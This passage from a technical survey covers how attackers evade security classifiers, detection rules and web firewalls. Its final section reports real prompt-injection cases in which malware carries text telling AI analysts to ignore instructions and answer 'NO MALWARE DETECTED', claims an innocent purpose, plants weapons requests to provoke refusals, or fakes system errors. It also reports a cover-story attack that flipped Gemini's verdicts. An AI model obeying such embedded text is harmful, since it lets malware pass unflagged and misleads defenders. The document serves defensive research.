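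Tree ensembles trained on real data turned out to be easier to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues tested models that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes, including 1,000 boosted trees and a random forest of 80 trees, both with an error rate of at most 0.25%. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, the tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by all four distance measures. The neural network may have been easier to fool than it appeared, because the search used against it could miss the smallest change that would work. But the linear classifiers, for which the team computed the smallest change exactly, were also harder to fool than the trees. These results come from images, not security data, and are now mainly of historical interest.

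### What realistic limits do to the attacker

Three studies from 2026 put limits on the attacker, and they reached very different results.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, gave every edit to a phishing site an effort score. They used data on 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features that are rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker could only move features towards legitimate. Each step scored 1 for surface features that a phisher can change within a day, such as the site's links or certificate, and 4 for features that take weeks to change, such as the domain's age or traffic. An exact search then found the evasion with the lowest total score for each page.

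The median cost was 2 for logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, enough to change one surface feature from suspicious to legitimate. For each model, the three most-edited features accounted for at least 82% of the edits. Keeping only eight features, most of them slow to change, didn't raise the median because the certificate was still among them.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features, not the complexity of the model, determines robustness. They support this with a proof that if some share of pages can evade with one edit at the minimum cost, then at least that share has the minimum evasion cost. The conclusion nearly restates the assumption, and whether the assumption holds depends on the classifier. If a classifier gave little weight to surface features, very few pages might be able to evade it this way. The experiment shows only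 that four classifiers trained in the ordinary way share a weakness.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found nearly the opposite result for network intrusion. The study applied the exact programme to a random forest and an XGBoost model trained to detect attacks in recorded traffic. The attacker could change 42 of 82 features, each within limits based on how much it normally varies. For each attack flow (the record of one connection), the solver looked for an evasion or proved that none existed within those limits.

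| Typical change allowed | Random forest, proved still detected | XGBoost, proved still detected |
|---|---|---|
| About double | at least 99.8% | 100.0% |
| About five times | at least 98.8% | at least 99.3% |

By contrast, Rajhans and Khawarey reported that XGBoost collapsed under Square Attack. Their data and alarm thresholds differed from Zaro's, and Square Attack could change every feature. Zaro kept the server's replies, the TCP flags and the initial window sizes fixed, reasoning that an attacker doesn't control them. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' tests use these features, but did not check.

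An exact proof also partly avoids the problem of impossible records. If no combination of values within the limits evades the model, no real connection within those limits can evade it. The weak point is the list of features assumed to be fixed, because an attacker who builds packets by hand can set the flags on outgoing ones, and a different request may draw a different reply.

An attacker may do better with a new kind of attack than by disguising a known one. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of training, XGBoost detected only 40.2% of that family's flows on average, and the random forest detected 76.2%.

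Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, altered real Windows malware instead of lists of features. Their main target was EMBER, a boosted-tree detector trained on files from 2018. Five automatic tools packed files, added sections, appended harmless content, or added and removed signatures. After alteration, 98.4% of the 18,750 files that EMBER had detected in one collection evaded it, as did 92.2% of the 25,204 it had detected in another.

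Those rates come from an old model tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. For each file, Košťál and Jureček kept the best result from six configurations of the tools, and they did not check that the altered files still worked. EMBER had also missed 58% of the first collection before the tools altered it. Its successor, EMBER2024, detected 97.6% of the same unaltered files, and the tools had little success against it. Most leading antivirus products also resisted the tools well.

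All three studies attacked boosted trees, so sharp thresholds alone can't explain the differences in their results. The attacker's control over the features probably explains more. A phisher creates nearly everything the classifier measures, while an intruder controls only one side of a network connection.

### Two kinds of exact reason

Because trees and rules consist of explicit conditions, logic can establish the reasons for a verdict exactly, with no sampling or approximation. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the verdict. For an input $x$, it is a set $S$ of features such that

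$$\text{for every input } z:\quad z_i=x_i\ \text{for all}\ i\in S\ \Rightarrow\ F(z)=F(x)$$

and no feature can leave $S$ without breaking this guarantee. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the verdict. It is a set $C$ such that

$$\text{for some input } z:\quad z_i=x_i\ \text{for all}\ i\notin C\ \text{ and }\ F(z)\neq F(x)$$

and no smaller part of $C$ is enough.

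An attacker can therefore use a contrastive reason to evade the classifier. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a contrastive reason with $k$ features yields an adversarial input that changes $k$ features. Kantchelian and colleagues' programme finds the input for the smallest contrastive reason when it is set to minimise the number of altered features. The result is still only a change in feature space, which the attacker must turn into a real input.

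Sufficient and contrastive reasons determine each other. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) first proved a version of this for explanations that hold across a whole classifier. Every such explanation of a verdict contradicts every counterexample in at least one feature. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) then proved the version for a single input, in which each reason of one kind is a minimal hitting set of all the reasons of the other kind. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would leave it missing one of those sets.

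The feature values in a sufficient reason fix the verdict, so an attacker must change at least one of them to flip it. An attacker can flip the verdict by changing only the features in a contrastive reason, so every contrastive reason must share at least one feature with every sufficient reason.

### What happens when the attacker signs the file

Suppose a detector calls a file malicious if it is packed and connects to the internet, or if it is unsigned and edits the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. An attacker's file has all four properties.

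There are two sufficient reasons, {packed, networked} and {unsigned, registry}, because either pair settles the verdict whatever the rest of the file is like. To flip the verdict, the attacker has to break both pairs. The contrastive reasons are therefore the four sets that take one property from each:

- {packed, unsigned}
- {packed, registry}
- {networked, unsigned}
- {networked, registry}

The duality also holds in the other direction. The sets {packed, networked} and {unsigned, registry} both share at least one property with each of the four contrastive reasons. A mixed pair such as {packed, unsigned} does not, because it has no property in common with {networked, registry}.

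The attacker then signs the file and changes nothing else. The detector still calls it malicious because it is still packed and networked. But {unsigned, registry} is correctly no longer a reason, so {packed, networked} is the only sufficient reason left. The contrastive reasons shrink to {packed} and {networked}, so changing either feature will now evade the detector.

The file still edits the registry, but this no longer appears in any sufficient or contrastive reason. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, in general, a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. An analyst who relies on the explanation may therefore never look at the registry edits, which could be how the malware restarts itself after a reboot.

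Shapley values shift in a similar way. Each property starts with an attribution of 0.25, measured against a file with none of the four properties. After the signing, the packed and networked properties get 0.5 each and the registry edits get 0.

A tree that implements the same rule might first ask whether the file is unsigned. The original path would be "unsigned, edits the registry, malicious", which omits the other sufficient reason. After the file is signed, the path would be "signed, packed, networked, malicious", which includes a signature that doesn't affect the verdict. A path accurately records the computation, but it can include conditions the verdict doesn't need and omit other sufficient reasons. The same applies to decision lists, which are learned rules that a classifier tries in order until one matches. The matching rule may be only part of the reason, because the earlier rules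 also had to fail. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) computes exact reasons of both kinds for these lists.

This attack works even if the explanation method has no flaws. An exact method correctly explains the classifier it analyses, unlike LIME in the scaffolding attack, which wrongly reported that a page passed because of its short address. But an attacker can still change the verdict, or change the true reasons for it without changing the verdict itself.

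An exact explanation also describes the file's features, not the file itself. EMBER's features record whether a signature is present. If an attacker attached an invalid signature, an exact explanation would correctly report how the classifier treated the file but could still mislead the analyst about whether to trust the signature.

### The cost of exact reasons

To find a sufficient reason, a method has to show that a set of features is sufficient by ruling out every counterexample, and that it is minimal by finding a counterexample for each feature it might drop. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Izza and Marques-Silva proved in 2021 that for random forests this task is complete for $D^P$, a complexity class that combines both kinds of question. The task is therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

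Listing every reason for a prediction is feasible for small tree ensembles. In the 2020 study, Ignatiev and colleagues listed all sufficient and contrastive reasons for each input to XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. On Spambase, a collection of emails, this took an average of 2.9 seconds per email and produced about 8 sufficient and 11 contrastive reasons. On a set of German credit data, it took 16.9 seconds per input and produced about 59 sufficient and 67 contrastive reasons.

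Those times would be acceptable for an alert that an analyst will spend several minutes on, but Zaro's XGBoost model had 300 trees with a depth of eight. Few analysts would read 59 reasons. If the software shows only one, the choice of reason affects what the analyst investigates.

The same study compared exact reasons with SHAP on 100 images, using an XGBoost model that tells real handwritten digits from fakes. The smallest contrastive reasons for an image involved about 60 pixels on average. Of the same number of top SHAP pixels, only 40% were among them. Ignatiev and colleagues rightly call this a significant correlation, since each image has 784 pixels, but SHAP's top pixels still omitted most of those in the smallest evasions.

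Finding the reasons for a larger forest's decisions requires better algorithms. One approach translates the forest into logical formulas and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true. Another compiles the forest once into a circuit, which software can then use to find the reasons. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) presents a much faster way to compile the circuit than earlier methods, but says that solver-based methods handle the most trees.

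Exact reasons have been hardest to compute for neural networks. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reported that exact methods did not scale to these networks in practice, and that exact reasons can be too long for people to take in.

### Reasons that hold only nearby

Most recent progress on neural networks comes from weakening the guarantee. A distance-restricted reason fixes the verdict only for inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

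$$\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le\varepsilon:\quad z_i=x_i\ \text{for all}\ i\in S\ \Rightarrow\ F(z)=F(x)$$

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes how existing tools for checking robustness can compute such reasons. The method can start with every feature fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, it uses the tool to check whether any input within the distance now gets a different verdict. If one does, the method fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

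*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that this is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features, and reports that a series of recent papers greatly improved the speed. *FAME* (2026) uses the restricted definition for neural networks. The duality with contrastive reasons also holds within the distance.

The restriction can make the sufficient reason empty. *VeriX* (2022) points out that this happens when no change within the distance flips the verdict, because no feature then has to stay fixed. Suppose the distance in the malware example is one changed property. No single change flips the verdict on the original file, so its restricted reason is empty. The analyst gets a non-empty reason, {packed, networked}, only after the attacker signs the file and is one change away from evading the detector.

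For nearly every attack flow tested on Zaro's intrusion detectors, no change to the 42 features within the smaller limit flipped the verdict. For those flows, a restricted reason would similarly include none of the 42 features if the other 40 stayed fixed.

A larger distance gives a more informative reason, but a determined attacker may exceed it. One tool that Košťál and Jureček used enlarged the malware in their second collection by more than 1,000% on average, which puts the altered files far outside any small distance from the originals.

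## How do attackers slip past hand-written detection rules, and can machine learning catch them?

Hand-written rules mostly look for a piece of text in a log, a web request or a file, so an attacker can often evade them by writing the same instruction differently. Learned decision trees mostly compare numbers with thresholds, and an attacker evades them by changing a number so it crosses a threshold.

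### What a rule looks for

Sigma is an open format for rules about events that computers log, such as a program starting. Software translates each rule into the query language of the organisation's SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects the logs and searches them. Here is a shortened version of a rule that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, use as an example:

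```
title: File Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE
logsource:
  category: process_creation
  product: windows
detection:
  selection_img:
    - Image|endswith: '\certutil.exe'
    - OriginalFileName: 'CertUtil.exe'
  selection_cli:
    CommandLine|contains: '-encode'
  condition: all of selection_*
```

Certutil is a Windows tool for managing certificates. It can also convert a file to Base64, a way of writing any data as plain text. Intruders use this to disguise data they are stealing. The rule for detecting this fires if the program is certutil and its command line, the instruction that started it, contains "-encode". The rule identifies certutil by either the file's name on disk or the original name stored inside the file, so renaming the file is not enough to evade it.

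Snort and Suricata apply rules to network packets. Each rule specifies a protocol, addresses and ports, and usually some text that the packet must contain. YARA, which *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) compares with Sigma, matches patterns in files and malware. ModSecurity is a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a website. It usually runs the Core Rule Set, a public collection of patterns typical of web attacks.

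### One action, many spellings

Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how easily attackers can evade Sigma rules. They took all 292 public rules that covered newly started Windows programs, which made up 41% of the public collection in February 2021. For each rule, they tried to run the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine and confirm that the rule fired. They then looked for another command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any additional one.

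Their successful evasions fell into five classes:

- **Insertion** adds characters that the program ignores, such as extra spaces or quotation marks.
- **Substitution** replaces part of the command with an equivalent, such as the long name of an option instead of the short one.
- **Omission** drops characters that the program doesn't need, such as a file extension.
- **Reordering** puts the options in a different order.
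- **Recoding** writes a value in another notation, such as a network address as a single number.

Uetz and colleagues could fully evade 110 rules and partially evade another 19, where they could evade at least one of several alternative conditions. Together these make up 44% of the rules. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers suspected that 51 more were evadable but couldn't confirm it. Another 12 rules were broken and didn't detect what they were meant to.

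These figures count individual rules rather than whole intrusions. An intruder who runs dozens of commands has to evade every rule that any of them would trigger, so the chance of staying hidden throughout is lower than 44% might suggest. But Sigma rules are public, so an intruder can test commands against them beforehand.

Rewriting the rules would only partly solve the problem. Rule authors often work from one observed attack, and a rule that covered every variation would be too complicated to write or too slow to run. In *Credible Threat Detection?*, Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) found that quality control in the Sigma project is informal and that contributors constantly adjust rules to reduce false alarms. They also found anecdotal evidence that some community changes make rules easier to evade.

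### Learning to spot a near miss

Uetz and colleagues noticed that an analyst can often recognise an evasive command quickly because it still contains most of the original attack. They built AMIDES, an open-source system that tries to do the same. It keeps the existing rules running and adds a classifier for events that resemble a rule without matching it.

Its training takes four steps:

1. Extract the text that each rule searches for, and label it malicious. Extract command lines from the organisation's own past events, and label them benign.
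2. Delete quotation marks and similar characters, split the text into words, and discard long numbers and very long strings.
3. Give each word a weight that is higher if the word is rare. In its textbook form, the weight is $n_t\log(N/N_t)$, where $n_t$ is how often word $t$ occurs in this text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $N_t$ is the number that contain the word.
4. Train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, to separate the rules from the benign events.

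This design handles some evasions better than others. The second step removes inserted quotation marks, and reordering makes no difference because the weights ignore word order. Substitution and recoding change the words, so AMIDES must rely on those that remain.

Uetz and colleagues collected 155 million program starts over four weeks from a company network with more than 50,000 users. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks and tested it on the other two, along with 512 evasions they had written themselves on test machines. AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions (70%) and raised no false alarms on 74,431,740 benign events. A comparison classifier that learned from real attack events instead of rules did equally well, so the rules apparently contain enough information for this task, and defenders don't have to stage an attack for every rule.

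AMIDES raised no false alarms, but the benign events were unusually uniform. They came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as PDF viewers, and included only 266 different program names. Administrators and programmers type far more varied commands, some of which look like attacks, so AMIDES might raise false alarms on their computers.

False alarms also rise sharply when AMIDES is made more sensitive than its default setting. Uetz and colleagues could raise the detection rate to 75% this way, but then only about one alert in ten was a real evasion. With 512 evasions in the test, that works out to roughly 3,500 false alarms in two weeks. A real network would probably see far fewer evasions, so an even smaller share of its alerts would be real.

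AMIDES could also learn to treat evasions as benign if the supposedly benign training events contained undetected ones. When Uetz and colleagues added 10% to 30% of their evasions to those events, the detection rate fell significantly, although AMIDES still caught many without false alarms. They recommend checking the data by hand before training.

### Naming the rule that almost fired

When an ordinary rule fires, the analyst sees its title and description. An evasion matches no rule, so AMIDES has to estimate which rule the attacker evaded. It has a separate classifier for each rule, trained on that rule's text and the same benign events. After an alert, AMIDES runs all these classifiers and shows the analyst the ten highest-scoring rules.

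This ranking is a post-hoc explanation. It shows the analyst which known attack a command resembles, which is probably more useful than a list of attributions showing that two words had high scores. For the evasions that AMIDES caught, the correct rule came first 63% of the time and was in the top ten 95% of the time. Of all 512 evasions, including those it missed, AMIDES both raised an alert and listed the correct rule for about two thirds.

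The explanation has the same weakness as other post-hoc methods, because the classifiers that rank the rules are not the one that raised the alert. An attacker might be able to raise another rule's rank by adding harmless words from that rule. Uetz and colleagues don't discuss attacks on the ranking, but they do discuss attackers who add common benign words to evade AMIDES altogether. They consider this difficult because an intruder gets only one attempt.

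### Same effect, different program

AMIDES relies on an evasive command sharing words with the original. *Catch Me If You Can* (Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPECTRA, a tool that automatically finds commands with the same effect but different wording, often by using another program. SPECTRA found evasions for 72.9% of the Windows rules tested, while the evasions from the AMIDES study covered 37.6%.

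They then ran both sets of evasions through AMIDES, the leading evasion detector, at a setting that produced no false alarms. It caught 69.9% of the evasions in the AMIDES set, the same share that Uetz and colleagues reported, but only 22.7% of SPECTRA's. The lower figure is a better guide to how AMIDES would do against a capable attacker, since Uetz and colleagues had looked for straightforward evasions.

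Defenders can also look for signs of disguise. MITRE maintains a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and its *Detection Strategy for Command Obfuscation* (2025) recommends watching for excessive escape characters, Base64 text and unusually long or random-looking commands. That should help against clumsy insertion and recoding, but probably not much against SPECTRA, whose commands have little disguise to remove. Tools that undo obfuscation reversed 4.5% of them, compared with 78.1% of the AMIDES evasions.

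### Learned weights for firewall rules

The Core Rule Set combines its rules by adding up points. Each rule has a severity from 2 to 5, and ModSecurity blocks a request if the rules it matches add up to more than a threshold. The total for a request $z$ is

$$s(z)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(z)$$

where $\phi_j(z)$ is 1 if rule $j$ matches and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the rule's severity. Administrators also choose one of four "paranoia levels", each of which adds more rules to the level below.

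*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) kept the rules but learned their weights from data. It studied SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them by mistake. All the detection rates below use a threshold that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, which is common in research but more than most websites could accept.

With the standard weights, ModSecurity detected 92.5% of attacks at the default level and only 68.6% at the strictest. The extra rules also matched legitimate requests, so the threshold had to rise. With learned weights, the strictest level detected between 99.0% and 99.5%. Scano and colleagues report an improvement of more than 45%, which is a relative gain over the standard weights at the strictest level. Compared with the standard weights at the default level, the gain was about seven percentage points.

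In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) tested firewalls against attackers who rewrite their queries. They used WAF-A-MoLE, which randomly changes a query without affecting what it does, for example by switching between capital and small letters, adding comments or writing numbers differently. The tool keeps the changes that lower the firewall's score, and they let it try up to 2,000 times per attack. They added attacks rewritten this way to the training data, then generated new ones against each finished model, which is a fairer test than reusing the old ones.

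The table shows their results for random forests at the strictest level and for ModSecurity at its best level on ordinary attacks.

| Dataset | Firewall | Ordinary attacks detected | Rewritten attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated queries | Standard weights | 66.82% | 45.86% |
| Generated queries | Learned | 87.00% | 64.30% |
| Generated queries | Learned, with adversarial training | 87.22% | 84.90% |
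| Real legitimate traffic | Standard weights | 92.80% | 59.50% |
| Real legitimate traffic | Learned | 99.56% | 87.45% |
| Real legitimate traffic | Learned, with adversarial training | 99.65% | 95.07% |

The 85% gain in robustness that Floris and colleagues report is again relative, since detection of rewritten attacks rose from 45.86% to 84.90%. They are wrong to call the standard firewall's rate of under 50% worse than random guessing, because random guessing that blocked 1% of legitimate requests would also block only 1% of attacks.

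They also tried a cheaper defence that limits how much any one rule can count. If an attacker can switch at most $\lambda$ rules on or off, the score of a weighted sum can change by at most

$$\lambda\,\max_j|w_j|$$

so keeping the largest weight small forces the attacker to silence more rules. On the data with real traffic, this model detected 98.26% of rewritten attacks without any adversarial training. On the generated queries, it detected only 58.68% at the same level. A real rewrite can affect several rules at once, so the calculation doesn't describe the attacker very well.

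The weights help explain why adversarial training worked. WAF-A-MoLE could often stop more than a third of the rules from firing, and ordinary training had put most of the weight on those rules. Adversarial training moved weight to rules that the tool couldn't stop and to rules that its changes triggered by accident. Pierazzi and colleagues found that such side effects can hinder malware authors, and here the defender uses them.

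A weighted sum is still easy to read, and administrators can copy the learned weights into the Core Rule Set. But some of those weights are negative, so a match with an attack pattern can count as evidence that a request is harmless. An attacker who knows this can trigger such a rule on purpose. The tests also cover only SQL injection and one rewriting tool, WAF-A-MoLE. It receives the firewall's score after every attempt, which real attackers rarely do, but a different tool might find changes that WAF-A-MoLE doesn't make.

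### Rules that software writes

Writing rules by hand is slow. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, examined 45 known software vulnerabilities. For 33 of them, attack code was public before the first detection rule, by a median of 22 days. They built Encore, a program that reads the attack code without running it and works out what traces it would leave in the target's logs. Encore doesn't use a language model. They also gave the same code to two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each to write rules.

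| | Encore | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities whose exploitation the rules found, of 45 | 43 | 32 | 31 |
| Cases where a rule fired on another vulnerability's logs, of 1,964 | 5 | 37 | 31 |
| Legitimate or web-crawler requests wrongly flagged as exploits | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Most of the models' alerts on the wrong vulnerability came from rules so broad that they matched any web address. Each model had one attempt and no tools, so a model that could test its rules on logs and revise them might do much better.

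*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) found a similar lack of precision in the Sigma rules that ChatGPT wrote, which were very similar even when the threat reports differed. The paper's own system produced more distinct rules, and in its best configuration every rule was valid, meaning that software could convert it into a SIEM query. However, a valid rule may still be easy to evade.

Shoaib and colleagues tested whether attacks could evade Encore's rules, but did not test the models' rules. They rewrote attacks on ten web vulnerabilities in 11 ways each, and Encore's rules caught 105 of the 110 variants. The rewriting never changed which page the attack requested, which favours the many Encore rules that look only for a request to the vulnerable page. Those rules are hard to evade, but they flagged legitimate visitors thousands of times. Encore's more specific rules, which also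 look for the attack's content, caught 72 of 77 variants without flagging any legitimate requests. This result is more impressive, but the rules need logs that record the body of each request, which many web logs leave out.

### Setting rules off on purpose

Attackers can also exploit detection rules through alert flooding, which means sending harmless traffic that matches the rules so that analysts have to sort through a mass of false alarms. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) notes that attackers can use a flood to hide a real attack, and describes two early tools, Stick and Snot, that read detection signatures and automatically generated matching packets. In response, Snort's developers added an option in version 1.8 to ignore packets that don't belong to an established connection, but this doesn't protect against floods that use protocols such as UDP,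 which have no connections.

The explanation for each alert is that a packet contained the text in the rule. This is little help to the analyst here, because it is equally true of real attacks and imitations.

Even a small flood can cause long delays. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) simulated a team of analysts who investigate alerts in order of arrival and spend the same time on each. Real alerts waited substantially longer when false ones made up only 1% to 16% of the total. Queueing theory explains why. If one analyst can handle $\mu$ alerts an hour and alerts arrive at random, keeping the analyst busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average wait in hours is

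$$W=\frac{\rho}{2\mu(1-\rho)}$$

An analyst who can handle ten alerts an hour and receives nine is busy 90% of the time, and the average alert waits 27 minutes. If an attacker adds 5% more alerts, the wait rises to about 52 minutes. The same increase would barely lengthen the wait if the analyst had more time to spare.

Defenders often respond to false alarms by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not trigger an alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to the public Sigma rules and counted 1,642 that added exclusions and only 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions probably last partly because analysts review a rule when it raises false alarms, and an exclusion stops those alarms.

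Exclusions give attackers another way past a rule. Some apply only to programs in a protected system folder, where an attacker needs special privileges to write files. Others apply to any program with a certain filename, which an attacker can copy. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an unprivileged program could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths. They read the rules but didn't test attacks, so some of these gaps may be hard to use in practice.

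An attacker could in principle combine the two methods by triggering the same false alarm until someone excludes it, and then carrying out the real attack in a form the exclusion covers. The rules' history is unlikely to show whether anyone has done this, because a maintainer who recognised the trick wouldn't have added the exclusion.

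## What happens when a language model does the explaining?

Text in a log or file can evade a detection rule, but the rule can't interpret an argument written there. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can, so whoever writes a malicious file can try to influence both the model's verdict and the reasons it gives.

Security teams already use language models for this work. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Code Insight, a feature of the file-scanning website VirusTotal, summarises in plain language what a piece of code does, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender analyses files to help teams spot malicious ones. Some analysts also connect general-purpose models to their own tools. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which a model helps the analyst examine a program, sometimes with permission to run commands.

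Using a language model to explain what a program does is appealing because it could save experts time. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert can take hours to weeks to analyse one program in detail. It describes a Cisco study in which several cooperating models took 46 minutes to analyse one fairly simple piece of malware.

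### Where the explanation comes from

A compiled program is often too large for a language model to read in full. Software therefore extracts the parts most likely to matter, such as readable text, the names of imported functions, and the stated maker and version. The model receives this evidence along with the defender's instructions, and returns a verdict and an explanation. Write $s$ for the instructions, $e(z)$ for the evidence extracted from file $z$, $v$ for the verdict and $r$ for the explanation. The model, with parameters $\theta$, generates

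$$(v,r)\sim p_\theta\bigl(v,r\mid s,\,e(z)\bigr)$$

The attacker writes $z$ and so controls part of $e(z)$, which the model receives together with $s$ as one stream of text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) explains that a model has no perfect built-in way to tell instructions from data and has to infer the difference from meaning and context. Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to treat text placed in the data as an instruction.

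Attributions don't have this weakness, because the software that computes them doesn't interpret sentences. They also have a fixed mathematical relation to the classifier; for example, SHAP's attributions must sum to the difference between two scores. No such relation connects the explanation $r$ to the computation that produced the verdict $v$. The explanation cannot have caused the verdict if the model writes the verdict first. When the explanation comes first, the verdict may depend on it, but may also depend on evidence the explanation omits.

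Either the verdict or the explanation can be wrong while the other is right. A model may correctly call a file malicious but invent the reason, or describe malicious code accurately but call it harmless. An attacker can also make both wrong without gradients or a joint loss, because one false sentence in the input can change the verdict and supply the reason for it.

### Messages to the machine

In June 2025, Check Point Research described a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained a message telling any AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The message failed on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued the analysis. The program looked half-finished, and Check Point Research could only guess at why the author had included the message.

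Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes what it calls the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection to evade AI detection. Researchers have since found an earlier sample. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The oldest family is FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment, meant for AI systems, that describes it as only a prime number generator. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

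The copying shows that such comments are easy to add, but not that they work. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is too unreliable to replace other kinds of evasion, but trying it takes almost no effort.

More recent malware is designed to stop the analysis rather than change its conclusion. Commercial language models refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons, and attackers have begun to exploit these refusals. In a June 2026 campaign that researchers named Hades, attackers planted malicious code in six Python packages for bioinformatics. Endor Labs found that the first 99 lines of the malicious file were a comment containing requests for biological and nuclear weapon designs, and all the working code was on line 101. A scanner that shows a model the start of the file might get a refusal and never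 reach line 101. Researchers at the security company Socket, quoted by SC Media, said that YARA rules and other ordinary methods still worked, and that the trick threatens only naive systems that consult a language model first.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes the same trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a third variation in a Mac program that the company links with high confidence to North Korean activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and similar failures. Their layout imitates the markers that an analysis tool might put around its own data, so a model could mistake them for real errors and abandon the task. Neither ESET nor SentinelLABS reports whether the text had any effect.

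A refusal gives the analyst no verdict or explanation to be misled by, but the attacker still evades detection if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as harmless. ESET recommends that missing output trigger further checks and that no single model be able to declare code safe on its own. This should be fairly easy to arrange. A request for nuclear weapon designs inside a bioinformatics package is also good evidence that something is wrong with the package.

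### A plausible cover story

Choi and colleagues found that direct commands no longer worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini had correctly identified and inserted text telling it to override its instructions, but it still didn't call any of them benign.

They then added a cover story to a part of each program that never runs. The text presented the program as a component of a real security product and said its suspicious functions were normal for one. This is believable because real security software also watches other programs, captures screens and starts automatically. They chose the approach in advance and showed each model each file only once. They also tested 40 malicious Linux programs.

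| Model | Windows files called benign, of 35 | Windows files called anything but malicious, of 35 | Linux files called benign, of 40 | Linux files called anything but malicious, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini's collapse is clear, but the downgrades for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues selected the 35 Windows files because Gemini had called them malicious. The other two models may have rated some of them only "suspicious" before the attack, so the table may overstate how many verdicts the cover story changed. The cover story had a smaller effect on confidence. On files that a model called malicious both before and after the attack, its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude, on a scale from 0 to 1.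 An analyst who sorts alerts by confidence might get to such files later.

The effect depended on the quality of the story. In an earlier comparison on Gemini, claiming that a program was an academic sample changed 14 of the 35 verdicts to benign, and claiming that it was for authorised security testing changed 18. The security-product story changed 29, because it accounted for the particular functions that had looked suspicious. It suited the Linux programs less well, since many of them resembled malware that takes over routers, cameras and similar devices.

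The cover story is a dual attack that changes only the input. Attackers have struggled to steer attributions on security data this way. Choi and colleagues used real malware, had no access to the model's internals, and chose the innocent explanation beforehand. They counted verdicts but did not measure how closely the explanations followed the cover story. They also assumed the altered programs still worked because the executable code was unchanged, and did not run them to check.

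The story could also backfire. When Claude kept its malicious verdict, it often cited the story itself as suspicious, reasoning that real products rarely excuse their behaviour to people who take them apart. Fetterman argues that text aimed at AI is always detectable because it has to be in plain text. That holds for a message addressed to "LLM and AI", but a cover story written like ordinary product documentation is much harder to recognise.

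These figures will soon be out of date. Check Point Research described Gemini 2.5 Pro as a leading model as early as June 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro are older than the Claude and GPT models that Shoaib and colleagues used to write detection rules. The three models' results also differ, which suggests that one model's susceptibility is a poor guide to another's.

### Comments that vouch for a bug

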